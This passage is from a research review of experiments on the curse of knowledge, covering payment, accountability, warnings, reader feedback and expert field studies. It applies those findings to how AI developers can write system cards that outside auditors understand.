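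Students without the prize guessed 64.8% on average, and students with it guessed 54.4%. In an earlier test, 50% of 32 uninformed tasters had got the drinks right, as expected from guessing. The prize cut the overestimate from about 15 percentage points to about 4. It didn't seem to change how the drinks tasted to the students themselves, since 84% of those with the prize and 79% of the rest said they could taste the difference. Apparently the prize made people better at allowing for what others didn't know.

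This experiment was small and asked each person only one question. Its figures are compatible with a true effect of anywhere between about 2 and 18 points. A student who thinks for a few more seconds can also work out that, with two drinks, people who can't taste any difference will still be right half the time. Someone predicting how many auditors will notice a hint in a system card has no such baseline. Still, this is the only payment experiment discussed here that both randomly assigned payment and asked about other people's understanding, so it deserves more weight on this question than the two in which everyone was paid.

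Another experiment by Epley and colleagues suggests that time matters as well. They had 96 students listen to phone messages that could be sincere or sarcastic, such as a man telling a friend that a comedian was so hilarious "you have to see him yourself". The students knew whether the man had loved or hated the show, and the friend didn't. They then said whether the friend would take the message as sarcastic. Here are the percentages who said yes:

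| | Student knew he hated the show | Student knew he loved it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% | 38 points |
| Told to take their time and consider carefully | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The friend heard the same message either way, so the gap between the columns measures how much the students' own knowledge affected their answers. The gap was large with a deadline and small enough to be due to chance without one. In a similar experiment that didn't mention pace, the bias remained, and Epley and colleagues suspect that the instruction to take time made the difference. The timed experiment had no group with ordinary instructions, so it isn't clear how much the deadline increased the bias and how much the advice to take time reduced it. Either explanation is a concern for developers, because companies often finish system cards just before a release, which is a bad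 time to judge how clear they are.

An older German experiment, which people also cite as evidence that incentives help, supports that claim less than they suppose. In *Hindsight bias*, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked 59 students 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote. A week later the students tried to recall what they had answered. By then they had seen all the correct answers, half of them straight after the first session and half just before the recall test. Only 28 of the students knew that the three people with the best recall would win 25 marks each.

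Hell and colleagues used a measure of bias much like the index $w$. If a student first guessed 15 cm, learned that the note was 15.9 cm long, and then recalled guessing 15.3 cm, the memory had moved a third of the way towards the true length, which counted as a bias of 33%.

Students who knew about the prize were somewhat less biased overall, but the difference could have been due to chance. The prize seemed to help under some conditions. Students who didn't know about it were more biased when they had seen the correct answers just before the recall test, while the timing made no difference for those who did know. The prize also helped only on questions where students hadn't been asked to write down a reason for their original answer. Writing a reason had a much clearer effect than the prize money. Average bias was about 3% on questions with a written reason and 12% on those without.

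Hell and colleagues suggest that the prize made students search harder for faint memories of what they had said. Searching harder wouldn't help a developer much, because a developer's memory doesn't contain an auditor's reading of a system card. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that payment would help people predict how readers will interpret a text.

Trying harder also helps only if people know which way to correct. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) studied numerical estimates that start from a given value. Motivating people to be accurate made them move further from that value only when they knew whether the truth was above or below it.

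This could explain part of the pattern in the payment experiments. In the taste test, it was obvious which way to adjust an estimate, because people who don't know which drink is which must do worse than people who do. In the company earnings experiment, the true figure could be above or below the forecasts, so a motivated student might not have known which way to adjust. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the direction was just as obvious in the picture experiment, and paid students still overestimated by 38 points.

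Developers know which way to correct their estimate of how many auditors will understand. Auditors have less information, so the estimate should nearly always be lower. It is harder to know how much lower, and for which passages.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether very large payments reduce bias in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They offered some students nothing for accuracy, some an ordinary laboratory payment, and some more than a month's income. The largest payments made people spend about 40% longer on the tasks, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The tasks covered four biases, including anchoring (letting a starting number pull an estimate towards it), but not the curse of knowledge. Anchoring is the closest of the four to the curse of knowledge, since Epley and colleagues explain egocentric predictions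 as a form of it. The result makes it doubtful that higher stakes, such as a professional's career, would remove whatever bias remains when people are offered a modest prize.

### Accountability and counterexplanation

Accountability is closer to developers' situation than payment is, because they often have to defend what they wrote but rarely get a bonus for predicting how auditors will read it. The main evidence comes from accounting. Kennedy, in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), tested whether having to justify a judgement to others reduces two biases in MBA students and professional auditors. These financial auditors correspond to AI developers, not to the readers of a system card, because they were the ones subject to the curse of knowledge.

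Kennedy started by distinguishing errors caused by too little effort from errors caused by the information in a person's head and how they use it. She expected accountability to reduce only the first kind, because it gives people a reason to think harder but doesn't change what they know or remember. She put the recency effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence that came last, in the first group and the curse of knowledge in the second.

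The results matched the prediction. Accountability removed the recency effect in the MBA students. The professional auditors didn't show that effect at all, and Kennedy guesses that they were already used to justifying themselves. Both groups showed the curse of knowledge, and accountability didn't reduce it in either. The recency result shows that the students didn't simply ignore the demand for justification, since it changed how they thought. It is harder to rule out that the auditors ignored it, because they had no recency effect to remove.

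Kennedy tested the curse of knowledge on two ordinary auditing tasks: judging whether a company could stay in business, and analytical review, in which an auditor compares a company's figures with expected figures. The auditors' experience evidently didn't protect them from the bias. In *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* (2001), Reeve, Holmes and colleagues had auditors at a large firm in Sydney evaluate a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent errors and fraud, and found that relevant experience did reduce the bias. Researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, so the more experienced auditors may have differed in other ways too. Perhaps experience helps only when it closely matches the task.

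Kennedy tested accountability, which she defines as the requirement to justify one's judgements to others. This involves neither a payment for accuracy nor a penalty for error, so her work doesn't show that rewards and punishments don't help, although later papers sometimes cite it that way. Payment and accountability can encourage different behaviour. A person paid for accuracy gains only by being right, whereas someone who has to justify a judgement can also gain by having a good argument ready, which a well-informed person can usually find. For example, a developer whose manager asks why a passage is clear could point to the sentence on page 94 that mentions the safeguards, and both might be satisfied whether or not an outside auditor would find the passage clear.

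Kennedy's third experiment, also published in 1995, tested counterexplanation, in which people who know an outcome explain why it might not have occurred. This eliminated the curse of knowledge. The result fits her distinction between the two kinds of error. Holding people accountable pushes them to think harder, but with the same reasons in mind, and those reasons mostly support the outcome they already know. Counterexplanation makes them produce reasons against that outcome, which an uninformed person would have found more persuasive.

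A developer could try something similar before publishing a system card. For the invented card that never states outright that a test ran with safeguards off, the developer would write down why a competent auditor might finish reading it and believe the safeguards were on. Perhaps the card describes the public product for ten pages before it reaches the test, or uses the same name for both versions of the model. Unlike a lower percentage estimate, the list would also show the developer which sentences to change. But nobody seems to have tested this. Explaining how a reader might go wrong differs from explaining why a company might have survived, and a developer who can't see the ambiguity may not be able to write the list.

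### Warnings

The best-known test of a warning is about hindsight. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), Fischhoff gave 109 people 27 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese (in the original story he is Chinese), with the correct answers marked. Participants had to say how likely they would have thought each answer if they hadn't been told which was right. Fischhoff compared their responses with those of people who hadn't seen the answers.

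| | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Hadn't seen the answers | 53% |
| Saw the answers, no extra instructions | 62% |
| Saw the answers, urged to work hard | 62% |
| Saw the answers, told about the bias and how to avoid it | 63% |

Neither urging people to work hard nor describing the bias made any real difference. Fischhoff told his "warning" group only that their responses were important and that they should pay close attention. He described the bias to the "debiasing" group, so the evidence that warning people about the bias failed in this experiment comes from that group, not the "warning" group.

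The warning that did describe the bias explained the error with a worked example, gave a likely reason for it, and asked people to look for reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right. This last request is close to the counterexplanation that worked for Kennedy. One likely reason the results differed is that Fischhoff only advised people to think of such reasons while they worked through 27 questions, and people can agree with advice without following it. His instructions also told people to be careful not to overcorrect, which may have weakened the warning. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so both explanations are guesses. The first would be easy to test by giving some people the advice and making others write the reasons down.

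Fischhoff's explanation is that people fit a new fact into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, and don't notice that this has changed how they see the question. A warning then comes too late to prevent the change. But he adds that explaining a process can sometimes undo its effects. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people false feedback about how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. People kept believing the feedback even after learning that it was rigged. When the researchers also explained why such beliefs tend to persist and how to weaken them, the false beliefs largely disappeared. Persisting in a discredited belief is a different error from the curse of knowledge, but the result is a reason not to conclude from one failed warning that no explanation could work.

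Later attempts to warn people about hindsight bias did little better. In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996), Pohl and Hell reported that neither complete information nor repeated testing reduced the bias. In *Hindsight Bias* (2007), an overview of the field, Blank, Musch and Pohl write that warnings have had "only limited success", which is more cautious than the popular claim that warnings do nothing. They add that asking people to imagine how things could have turned out differently has sometimes worked better, but that reducing the bias by much usually takes a lot of effort.

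It is uncertain how much of this applies to predicting what another reader will understand. In hindsight experiments, people misjudge what they themselves knew or would have known. They may want to look clever, and they may have an old answer to remember. A developer predicting an auditor's understanding doesn't have the same motive or an earlier answer to recall. However, Hell and colleagues mention a 1978 experiment by Wood in which hindsight bias was the same whether students gave their own earlier answers or answered as other students would. If the same mechanism causes hindsight bias and developers' misjudgments of auditors, the failure of warnings in hindsight experiments suggests that they would fail with developers too. The experiment on graphs of polling data also suggests this, since instructions to ignore the story didn't remove the bias there either.

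The experiment most directly relevant to technical experts is by Hinds (1999), who studied how well people predict novices' performance. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, experts in using a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would need to learn the basics. Hinds also tried to correct such predictions, for example by making people aware of problems that could come up during the task, but the experts still underestimated how long novices would take.

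This experiment is closer to documentation than the trivia questions are, because the experts had real skill and the novices were other people. Its results also suggest that an AI company might get a better estimate from a colleague who knows the field moderately well than from an expert who has been warned. But predicting how long someone will take to learn a device is still fairly different from predicting what they will conclude from a document.

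### What the experiments support

The claim that nothing reduces the overestimate is best supported for general warnings, though most of that evidence concerns people's memory of what they knew. For accountability, the claim rests mainly on Kennedy's experiments. It is unproven for payment, because the experiment most often cited for it had no unpaid group, and the taste test, which did have one, found that a prize removed most of the overestimate. A fair guess is that an accuracy incentive would make developers somewhat less overconfident on average but wouldn't help them identify which passages auditors will misread.

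The remedies that worked best in these experiments made people write reasons down. Counterexplanation removed the bias in Kennedy's experiment, and writing reasons for their original answers protected the German students' memories better than a cash prize did. Asking only for more effort mostly failed, except where a little extra thought was enough to find the right answer. But writing things down didn't always help. Hell and colleagues mention a 1987 experiment by Davies in which people wrote down their thoughts about psychology experiments before learning the results. Two weeks later, when they had to judge how likely each result had seemed beforehand, their notes hadn't reduced the bias.

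A developer who writes down possible misreadings is also guessing, because the list can include only those the developer can imagine, and the curse of knowledge makes them harder to imagine.

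## Experiments on feedback, training and testing with readers

Readers can reveal misreadings that a writer didn't foresee. In several experiments, people predicted others' reactions better, or wrote more clearly, after asking them or watching them struggle with a text. But what people learned from one message didn't always help them with the next, and most participants were students or schoolchildren.

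### Asking instead of imagining

Taking another person's perspective, as writers are often advised to do with their readers, didn't consistently help people judge that person more accurately in the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018). If anything, it made them slightly less accurate. The tasks included recognising emotions in faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting what a spouse would like. Imagining someone else's point of view made people rely less on their own, but what they relied on instead was no better a guide. About 68% of the 336 people the researchers surveyed expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy.

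The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner or asking the partner about half or all of the statements.

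| Strategy | Predictions exactly right (out of 20) | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Their own choice | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues point out that their statements were unrelated, so an answer about one gave no clue about the rest. The parts of a system card are more closely connected. An auditor who misunderstands the name of a test setting on page 12 will probably misunderstand it on page 94 too, and one conversation could reveal both problems.

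The last column suggests that people who feel they know their readers may be wrong. Everyone greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and those who thought they had done well hadn't clearly done better than the rest.

It matters what a developer asks an auditor for. An auditor who has misread a passage may sincerely say that it was clear, like the confident but mistaken listeners in the 2002 experiment. Asking a spouse for an opinion is easier because the spouse knows the answer.

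### A verdict or a record of the misreading

*Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of feedback using a version of the phone-message task from Epley and colleagues. In one story, Tom tells his friend Eileen in a voicemail that he "can't think of better ways to spend my Tuesday evenings" than at a dance class. The 142 student participants knew whether the class had been fun or dull, but Eileen didn't. They rated how she would take the message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). Eileen had no reason to suspect sarcasm, so the researchers counted 1 as the right answer.

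After each rating, one group learned how accurate their rating was, on a scale from "completely right" to "completely wrong". A second group read what the friend did next (Eileen, for example, planned to look for her dancing shoes as soon as she got home), and a third group read something irrelevant. Then everyone rated the same message again. The first two columns below give the average ratings for the stories in which Tom was sarcastic.

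| | First rating | Second rating | Gap between sarcastic and sincere stories (second rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| Told how wrong they were | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Shown the friend's reaction | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.00 |

As in the original task, the gap in the last column measures the curse of knowledge. Telling students how wrong they were reduced the gap by about a third. The effect of their own knowledge, expressed as a correlation, was 0.47 without feedback and 0.33 with this feedback. Showing them the friend's reaction removed the effect.

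The first column suggests that telling students how wrong they were helped them with later stories more than showing them how friends had misread earlier ones. Students who learned only how wrong they were gave much lower first ratings. Students who had seen friends' reactions to earlier stories still gave each new story a first rating about as high as students who'd had no feedback (the difference could be due to chance). They got the second rating right because they had just read the answer.

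Even that improvement may not reflect a better understanding of the listener. Damen and colleagues suspect that these students had learned how the task worked. The right answer was always "sincere", so students who noticed this could score well without thinking about the friend. In the 1989 earnings experiment, where the right correction could be in either direction, feedback had no consistent effect.

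A second experiment checked whether rating each message twice had affected the results. Another 90 students gave only one rating per story, half of them after reading the friend's reaction. When Damen and colleagues combined these students with two of the earlier groups, the average rating was 1.6 with the reaction and 3.9 without it. The reaction accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.68). The gap between sarcastic and sincere stories again disappeared only for students who saw the reaction.

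Suppose a system card says, "We ran this evaluation on the research configuration," and the developer means that the safeguards were off. If an auditor writes only "unclear" in the margin, the developer knows that something is wrong but not what. The developer might add a version number, explain the word "evaluation" or move the sentence to another page, but none of these changes would tell auditors that the safeguards were off.

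Now suppose the auditor writes down what the sentence seems to mean: "They tested the public model with some extra logging, so the filters were on, and the low score may only show that the filters work." The developer can now see which fact was missing, what the auditor wrongly assumed instead, and which conclusion that assumption distorted. Adding "with all safeguards off" would fix the sentence. Notes like this also let the developer find misreadings by auditors who were confident they understood the sentence and would never have marked it as unclear.

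The developer should probably make a prediction before reading the auditor's account. In Damen and colleagues' experiments, students who guessed a friend's reaction before seeing it gave themselves less credit for considering the friend's perspective than students who saw the reaction first. The researchers tentatively suggest that these students lost confidence when they discovered their errors. A developer who reads the auditor's account without predicting anything first may feel that they knew it all along.

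Experiments on writing suggest that writers benefit from seeing what readers do with their text, though they don't show that being told only whether the text worked is useless. *The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009) reviews several of these experiments. In a 1992 experiment, Traxler and Gernsbacher had people describe geometric figures so that readers could identify them. Writers who got even minimal feedback from readers improved their descriptions and wrote better ones for new figures, while writers without feedback didn't improve.

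Holliway and McCutchen had fifth- and seventh-grade pupils write descriptions of figures, then told each pupil in one sentence whether their description had picked out the right figure. One group then revised their descriptions. A second group first rated three classmates' descriptions, and a third first used three classmates' descriptions to find the right figures. The third group wrote the best revisions and the best new descriptions. An AI company could easily copy this by having developers answer factual questions from a rival's system card, which they would read as outsiders, before they revise their own.

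Rijlaarsdam and colleagues also describe a set of studies by Couzijn in which the writers did have inside knowledge. Pupils learned to carry out a simple physics experiment and then wrote a manual for a classmate. Three weeks later, some watched videos of two readers trying to follow a manual while thinking aloud, and then revised their own. They improved their manuals more than pupils who revised without watching anyone. The effect size was 1.74 for pupils who watched readers of their own manual, 2.56 if they also received written comments, and 0.47 if they watched readers of someone else's.

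These effects are very large, probably in part because the text was short and readers either completed the task or didn't. An auditor reading a system card has no comparable task, so a developer would have to create one, for example by asking the auditor to state the conditions under which each result holds. The comparison is still useful because watching one's own readers helped far more than watching other people's, which also helped somewhat.

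Reminding writers of their audience seems to help less than giving them feedback from readers. Sato and Matsushima found that telling ninth-graders to attend to their readers didn't improve their texts, while feedback from readers did, and the benefit carried over to later texts. In an earlier version of the voicemail experiment, researchers asked people what the listener knew and corrected any wrong answers, yet people still expected the listener to hear the sarcasm. Similarly, a developer can know that regulators haven't seen the test logs and still misjudge how they will interpret a sentence.

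A company would need only a few test readers to find the passages that most auditors misread. If 70% of auditors would misread the sentence about the research configuration, and test readers resemble real auditors and read independently, the chance that at least one of three test readers will misread it is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. But even with five readers, the chance of finding a misreading that affects only one auditor in ten is 41%.

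### Training writers on readers' problems

Testing every passage takes time, so it would help if writers could learn from some readers how to anticipate others. *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?* (Schriver, 1994) reports the most encouraging evidence that they can. Schriver got the idea from an impression that colleagues who regularly tested documents on readers planned their texts better than writers with years of editing experience.

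Schriver studied 117 students in ten college writing classes. In five classes, 43 students worked through ten lessons, each built around a badly written introduction to part of the university's computer system. They marked the passages they expected to confuse a beginner and described each problem. Then they read a transcript of a real beginner thinking aloud while trying to understand the same text, and used it to find problems they had missed. The teachers gave no feedback on their answers. The 74 students in the other classes learned about audiences through more usual methods, such as role play, critiques of each other's work and detailed comments from teachers.

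Before and after the course, all the students predicted which parts of short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek* would confuse first-year students. To check the predictions, Schriver had 30 first-year students read the articles aloud and comment as they went, and counted any difficulty that at least three of them had with the same piece of text. In the classes that used transcripts, the average number of correct predictions rose by 62%, from 3.25 to 5.25. In the other classes it fell from 3.04 to 2.46, which could be due to chance.

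After studying the transcripts, students also named more problems per text, about 7.4 compared with 4.7 before, and this alone would produce more correct predictions. Schriver therefore checked whether they were naming problems indiscriminately, and found that they had become better at distinguishing passages that confused readers from passages that didn't. Repeated study of the answers weakened this ability in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments.

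The result most relevant to under-disclosure is that students noticed more missing information after the lessons. Before the lessons, they mostly criticised what was on the page. Afterwards, they named an average of 3.76 problems per text caused by something the writer had left out, up from 0.84. In the other classes, the number rose only from 0.65 to 0.96. The transcripts apparently taught students to notice gaps that are hard to see for anyone who can fill in the missing information themselves.

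But these figures count every omission that students named, whether or not readers had trouble with it. Schriver also estimated them from a sample of 400 descriptions. The report gives the same two post-training figures for a different classification, which separates problems larger than a sentence from smaller ones. Either nearly all the omissions were also large-scale problems, or one set of figures contains a copying error.

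Schriver both devised and tested the method, and the students who used transcripts had practised almost exactly the task in the final test. The students were also judging other people's articles on subjects unfamiliar to them. A developer has to overcome inside knowledge, which may be harder. But the students trained on computer instructions and got better at judging science journalism, so they had learned more than a list of faults in one kind of text.

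Practice without such transcripts may help much less. In the three experiments of *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* (2024), players gave clues to help each other guess words. They considered the other player's perspective from the start, but improved over the rounds in only one experiment, and only slightly. Developers may likewise learn little about their readers by publishing more system cards unless they find out what those readers understood.

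An AI company could build its own training course from an earlier system card. Auditors would think aloud while reading the card, and developers would predict the auditors' problems before reading the transcripts. The best test would be whether the next card those developers write leaves auditors with fewer false beliefs than a card by colleagues who hadn't taken the course.

### General training against bias

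Some companies might prefer a short course on cognitive biases, which doesn't require auditors. In the second of two experiments in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), 238 people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a computer game for about an hour. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their biased judgements. One of the three biases was social projection, the tendency to assume that others think and feel as we do. The game reduced this bias by $d = 1.11$ immediately and $d = 0.54$ twelve weeks later, compared with 0.49 and 0.14 for the video.

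This experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a similar test twice. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) included one in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means no bias, the untrained group's projection score rose only from 47 to 48. Playing the game raised scores from 50 to 67, and watching someone else play it raised them from 49 to 61. The video raised them from 48 to 52, which wasn't clearly better than no training.

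In both studies, people who watched the video were better than those who played the game at naming the bias in an example immediately afterwards, but they reduced their own projection less. A developer could therefore learn from a lecture to spot the curse of knowledge in a colleague's draft and still write the next card the same way.

The measure of projection only loosely resembles the problem developers face. In one typical question, participants say whether it is good that US Supreme Court judges serve for life, and then estimate what percentage of Americans agree with them. In others, they say how adventurous they are and how adventurous another participant is likely to be. Both kinds of question are about shared opinions and traits, whereas a developer has to predict what someone who lacks a particular fact will understand.

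The scoring is a bigger problem. On questions like the one about judges, people lose points for overestimating how many others agree with them but not for underestimating it. A developer who predicted that 5% of auditors would work out from the invented system card that the safeguards were off would get full marks under this rule, even though 30% do. On the questions about traits, people score better the more their rating of the other person differs from their rating of themselves, whether or not it is accurate. The training clearly made people assume less similarity between themselves and others, but that can happen without any gain in accuracy, as Eyal and colleagues found when people imagined others' perspectives.

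### AI models as test readers

Auditors' time is scarce, so a company might ask a language model to read its drafts instead. The experiments above all used human readers and can't show whether this works, but they suggest how to try it. The developer could give the model only the card and ask a factual question, such as whether the safeguards were on during a certain test. A wrong answer would reveal a possible misreading, which would be more useful than the model's opinion on whether the passage is clear.

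A model in a new session has an advantage over a colleague as a test reader, because it need not have seen any of the company's internal discussions. But a model trained on many similar documents might correctly guess what "research configuration" means when most human auditors wouldn't, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the card was clear. A model could also list many supposed problems that would never trouble an auditor.

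Schriver's scoring method could measure both kinds of error. Human auditors would read some old cards, and the company would note which passages at least a tenth of them misread. It would then count how many of those passages the model also misreads or flags, and how often the model flags passages that the auditors understood. Without such a comparison, a model's correct answers are weak evidence that people will understand the card.

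If a developer gives a model the internal test logs and has it write the card, the draft may rely on facts from the logs that it never states. The developer, who also knows those facts, may not notice that they are missing. A separate model session given only the draft would be a better check than the session that wrote it.

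## Field studies of experts who write or report to outsiders

Doctors, lawyers and engineers have years of practice and more to lose from being misunderstood than most laboratory participants, who lost nothing. The evidence from medicine suggests that doctors still haven't learned to predict their readers better. In law and engineering, other causes often explain unclear documents at least as well as the curse of knowledge does.

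### Doctors handing over patients

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago. At the end of an overnight shift, the outgoing doctor spent 10 to 15 minutes telling a replacement about the patients. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the conditions were better than in many hospitals because the doctors talked face to face in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising.

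The researchers then interviewed the two doctors. The outgoing doctor predicted what the replacement would name as the most important information about each patient, and the reasons behind it. The replacement listed what the outgoing doctor had conveyed. Both could look at the written handover notes during the interview. The researchers completed 52 interviews (59% of those possible), covering 72 patients.

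In patient handovers, outgoing doctors failed to convey the most important piece of information about a patient 60% of the time, although they believed they had conveyed it. Outgoing and incoming doctors also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, yet both rated the handovers highly.

The replacement was a doctor with similar training, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain much of this. But the replacement hadn't spent the night with these patients. Similarly, an auditor who has tested other companies' models knows the field well but knows little about how this developer ran this test.

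The 60% figure measures disagreement about what mattered most, so a handoff could count as a failure if the replacement heard about a patient's allergy but ranked something else higher. The outgoing doctors also made yes-or-no predictions. One who thought an item had a 70% chance of getting across would look as confident as one who was certain. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 11-point overestimate in Keysar and Henly's experiment with spoken sentences. The study also didn't have anyone who had missed the night shift predict the replacements' answers, so some of the error may be general overconfidence rather than the curse of knowledge.

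Keysar, who also worked on the handover study, told UChicago Medicine that one might expect less miscommunication when the stakes are high, but that "the opposite is true". The study shows that high stakes don't prevent miscommunication, which is consistent with the weak effects of very large payments on other biases. It can't show that high stakes make miscommunication worse, because it had no low-stakes handovers for comparison.

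Outgoing doctors communicated tasks successfully 65% of the time and advice about what to do if something happened 69% of the time, compared with 38% for plain facts. A developer could apply this by adding advice to a fact. For example, a system card that says the safeguards were off could add, "If you are assessing the public product, don't use this score." But Chang and colleagues didn't assign facts and tasks at random, and a doctor may remember a task better because it is the next thing to do.

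A later study of 40 doctors training in paediatrics, *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, found failures in half of 38 handovers, although the doctors used a standard format and the receiver could ask questions. The most common failure, in 12 handovers, was a missing plan for what might go wrong. In 10 handovers, the doctor passed on incorrect information. Yet 67% of the doctors felt very or fairly confident about the content of their handovers. The observers checked whether doctors followed a protocol but didn't test what the receiver understood, so the study is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of the curse of knowledge.

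### Lawyers and legal prose

In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson gave lawyers contracts in both traditional legal language and plain English to test several explanations of why contracts are so hard to read. One was the curse of knowledge, the possibility that lawyers have read so much legal language that they no longer notice how difficult it is for everyone else.

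Lawyers understood both versions much better than other people did, but MIT News reports that they too had a harder time with the traditional one. The researchers argue that this refutes the curse of knowledge as an explanation, because if lawyers found legal language easy, they should have recalled both versions equally well. Lawyers also rated the plain versions as just as enforceable and tended to prefer them. Gibson told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that "the lawyers overwhelmingly always wanted plain English", no matter how the researchers put the question.

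This is a good argument against one version of the curse of knowledge. People can't mistakenly assume that others find a style as easy as they do if they don't find it easy themselves. Lawyers who prefer the plain version have also evidently noticed the difference, so a failure to notice it probably doesn't explain their prose.

But "refutes" is too strong, because the test measured how well lawyers read contracts, not how well they predict what a client will understand. Lawyers understood the traditional contracts better than other people did, and they could still underestimate that gap. They were also reading contracts someone else had written. A lawyer who drafted a clause knows what it is supposed to do, and may find it clear for that reason, however tangled the grammar. This knowledge of the content is the bigger worry for system cards.

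Gibson guessed in 2023 that lawyers write legal language, even though they don't like it, because they reuse contracts that courts have already enforced and squeeze new definitions and restrictions into the middle of old sentences. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this in two preregistered experiments in *Even laypeople use legalese*. They asked people to write official laws and unofficial legal texts with equally complex content. People wrote the laws in a more convoluted way, and it made no difference whether they built up the text in stages or wrote it from scratch.

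Martínez and colleagues analysed 59 million words of text and found far more complex sentence structures in laws than in six other kinds of writing. They also found that people with no legal training wrote this way. These people had no expert knowledge to mislead them about their readers, so the curse of knowledge can't be necessary for this kind of bad writing. The researchers concluded that people may use convoluted sentences to signal authority, much as a magic spell has to sound like a spell.

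A specialist in drafting contracts calls the 2024 experiments poorly designed in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* (Adams on Contract Drafting), and made a similar complaint about the 2023 ones. The 2024 result is also better evidence of where convoluted sentences come from than of why they survive. Even if editing does not create such sentences, lawyers still reproduce them when they copy old contracts.

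Both causes could easily affect safety documentation. A team in a hurry may reuse the evaluation section of its last system card, including a phrase such as "the research configuration" that made sense two models ago. It may also adopt the tone of a scientific paper or a legal disclosure because it thinks a serious document should sound that way. In either case, telling the writers about the curse of knowledge would do little good. A better template, or a regulator who said that plain language was acceptable, might help more.

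A company could find out which problem it has by showing its developers a passage from a system card next to a plainer version with the same content. If they think the two are equally difficult, they may be misjudging their readers. If they say the plainer version is easier but would still publish the original, convention or legal caution is more likely to be the problem.

The legal studies are about how people express information, but safety documentation can also omit it. For example, a system card can be written in plain English and still leave out the fact that the safeguards were off.

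### Predicting readers' problems

In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), De Jong and Lentz asked 15 technical writers, who specialise in making documents clear, to predict the problems readers would have with a public information brochure. They then tested the brochure on 30 people from its intended audience, some of whom put plus and minus signs next to passages and explained their marks. The writers predicted only a small share of the readers' problems, named many that the readers hadn't mentioned, and rarely agreed with each other.

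Elling and Lentz, in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model* (2003), a Dutch article on a checklist for judging texts, put the experts' success rate at no more than 15% in this study and two others, but they also list studies with rates of 63% to 100%. Some of the difference comes from how researchers count. One study with a rate of 80% counted a success whenever an expert underlined a passage that had troubled readers, even if the expert had a different problem in mind. Some studies also report what a group of experts found together, which is bound to be more than one expert finds alone. Experts had a checklist or guideline in the studies with high rates and none in those with low rates, so checklists might seem to help.

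Elling and Lentz tested that possibility with a leaflet for a drug against dizziness and travel sickness. Their "experts" were advanced students of communication, some of whom may already have graduated. Eighteen learned to use a 15-point checklist and 14 worked without one. Everyone had to predict as many of the readers' problems as possible without naming any that readers wouldn't have, and the best predictor in each group could win a prize.

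The researchers compared the predictions with 28 problems that 30 readers had encountered in the leaflet. A comprehension test had confirmed 17 of these, and at least six readers had mentioned each of the other 11.

| | With checklist (18 people) | Without checklist (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the whole group found (out of 28) | 20 | 16 |
| Average number each person found | 2.1 | 2.2 |
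| Share of a person's predictions that matched one of the 28 | 18% | 21% |

The checklist made no real difference. Each person found fewer than one in ten of the problems, even though there was a prize for doing well. Everyone was eligible for the prize, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found even fewer problems without it.

The table also shows that the experts' successes overlapped little. If each of the 18 people with the checklist had found 2.1 of the 28 problems at random, together they would have found about $28 \times [1 - (1 - 2.1/28)^{18}] \approx 21$, almost exactly as many as they did find. The same calculation for the other group gives about 19, but that group found 16. This is only a rough guide because it treats everyone as equally skilled. Still, it suggests that a second colleague would mostly find different problems from the first.

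This makes a large internal review less useful than it looks. The 18 people with the checklist named 130 problems in total, so a writer would have had to pick out the 20 that mattered from 110 others. Elling and Lentz asked specialists to judge a sample of the other problems that at least two people had named, in case the readers had failed to mention something important. These problems' average ratings were below 5 out of 10. Testing the text on a few readers would probably be a better use of the same time.

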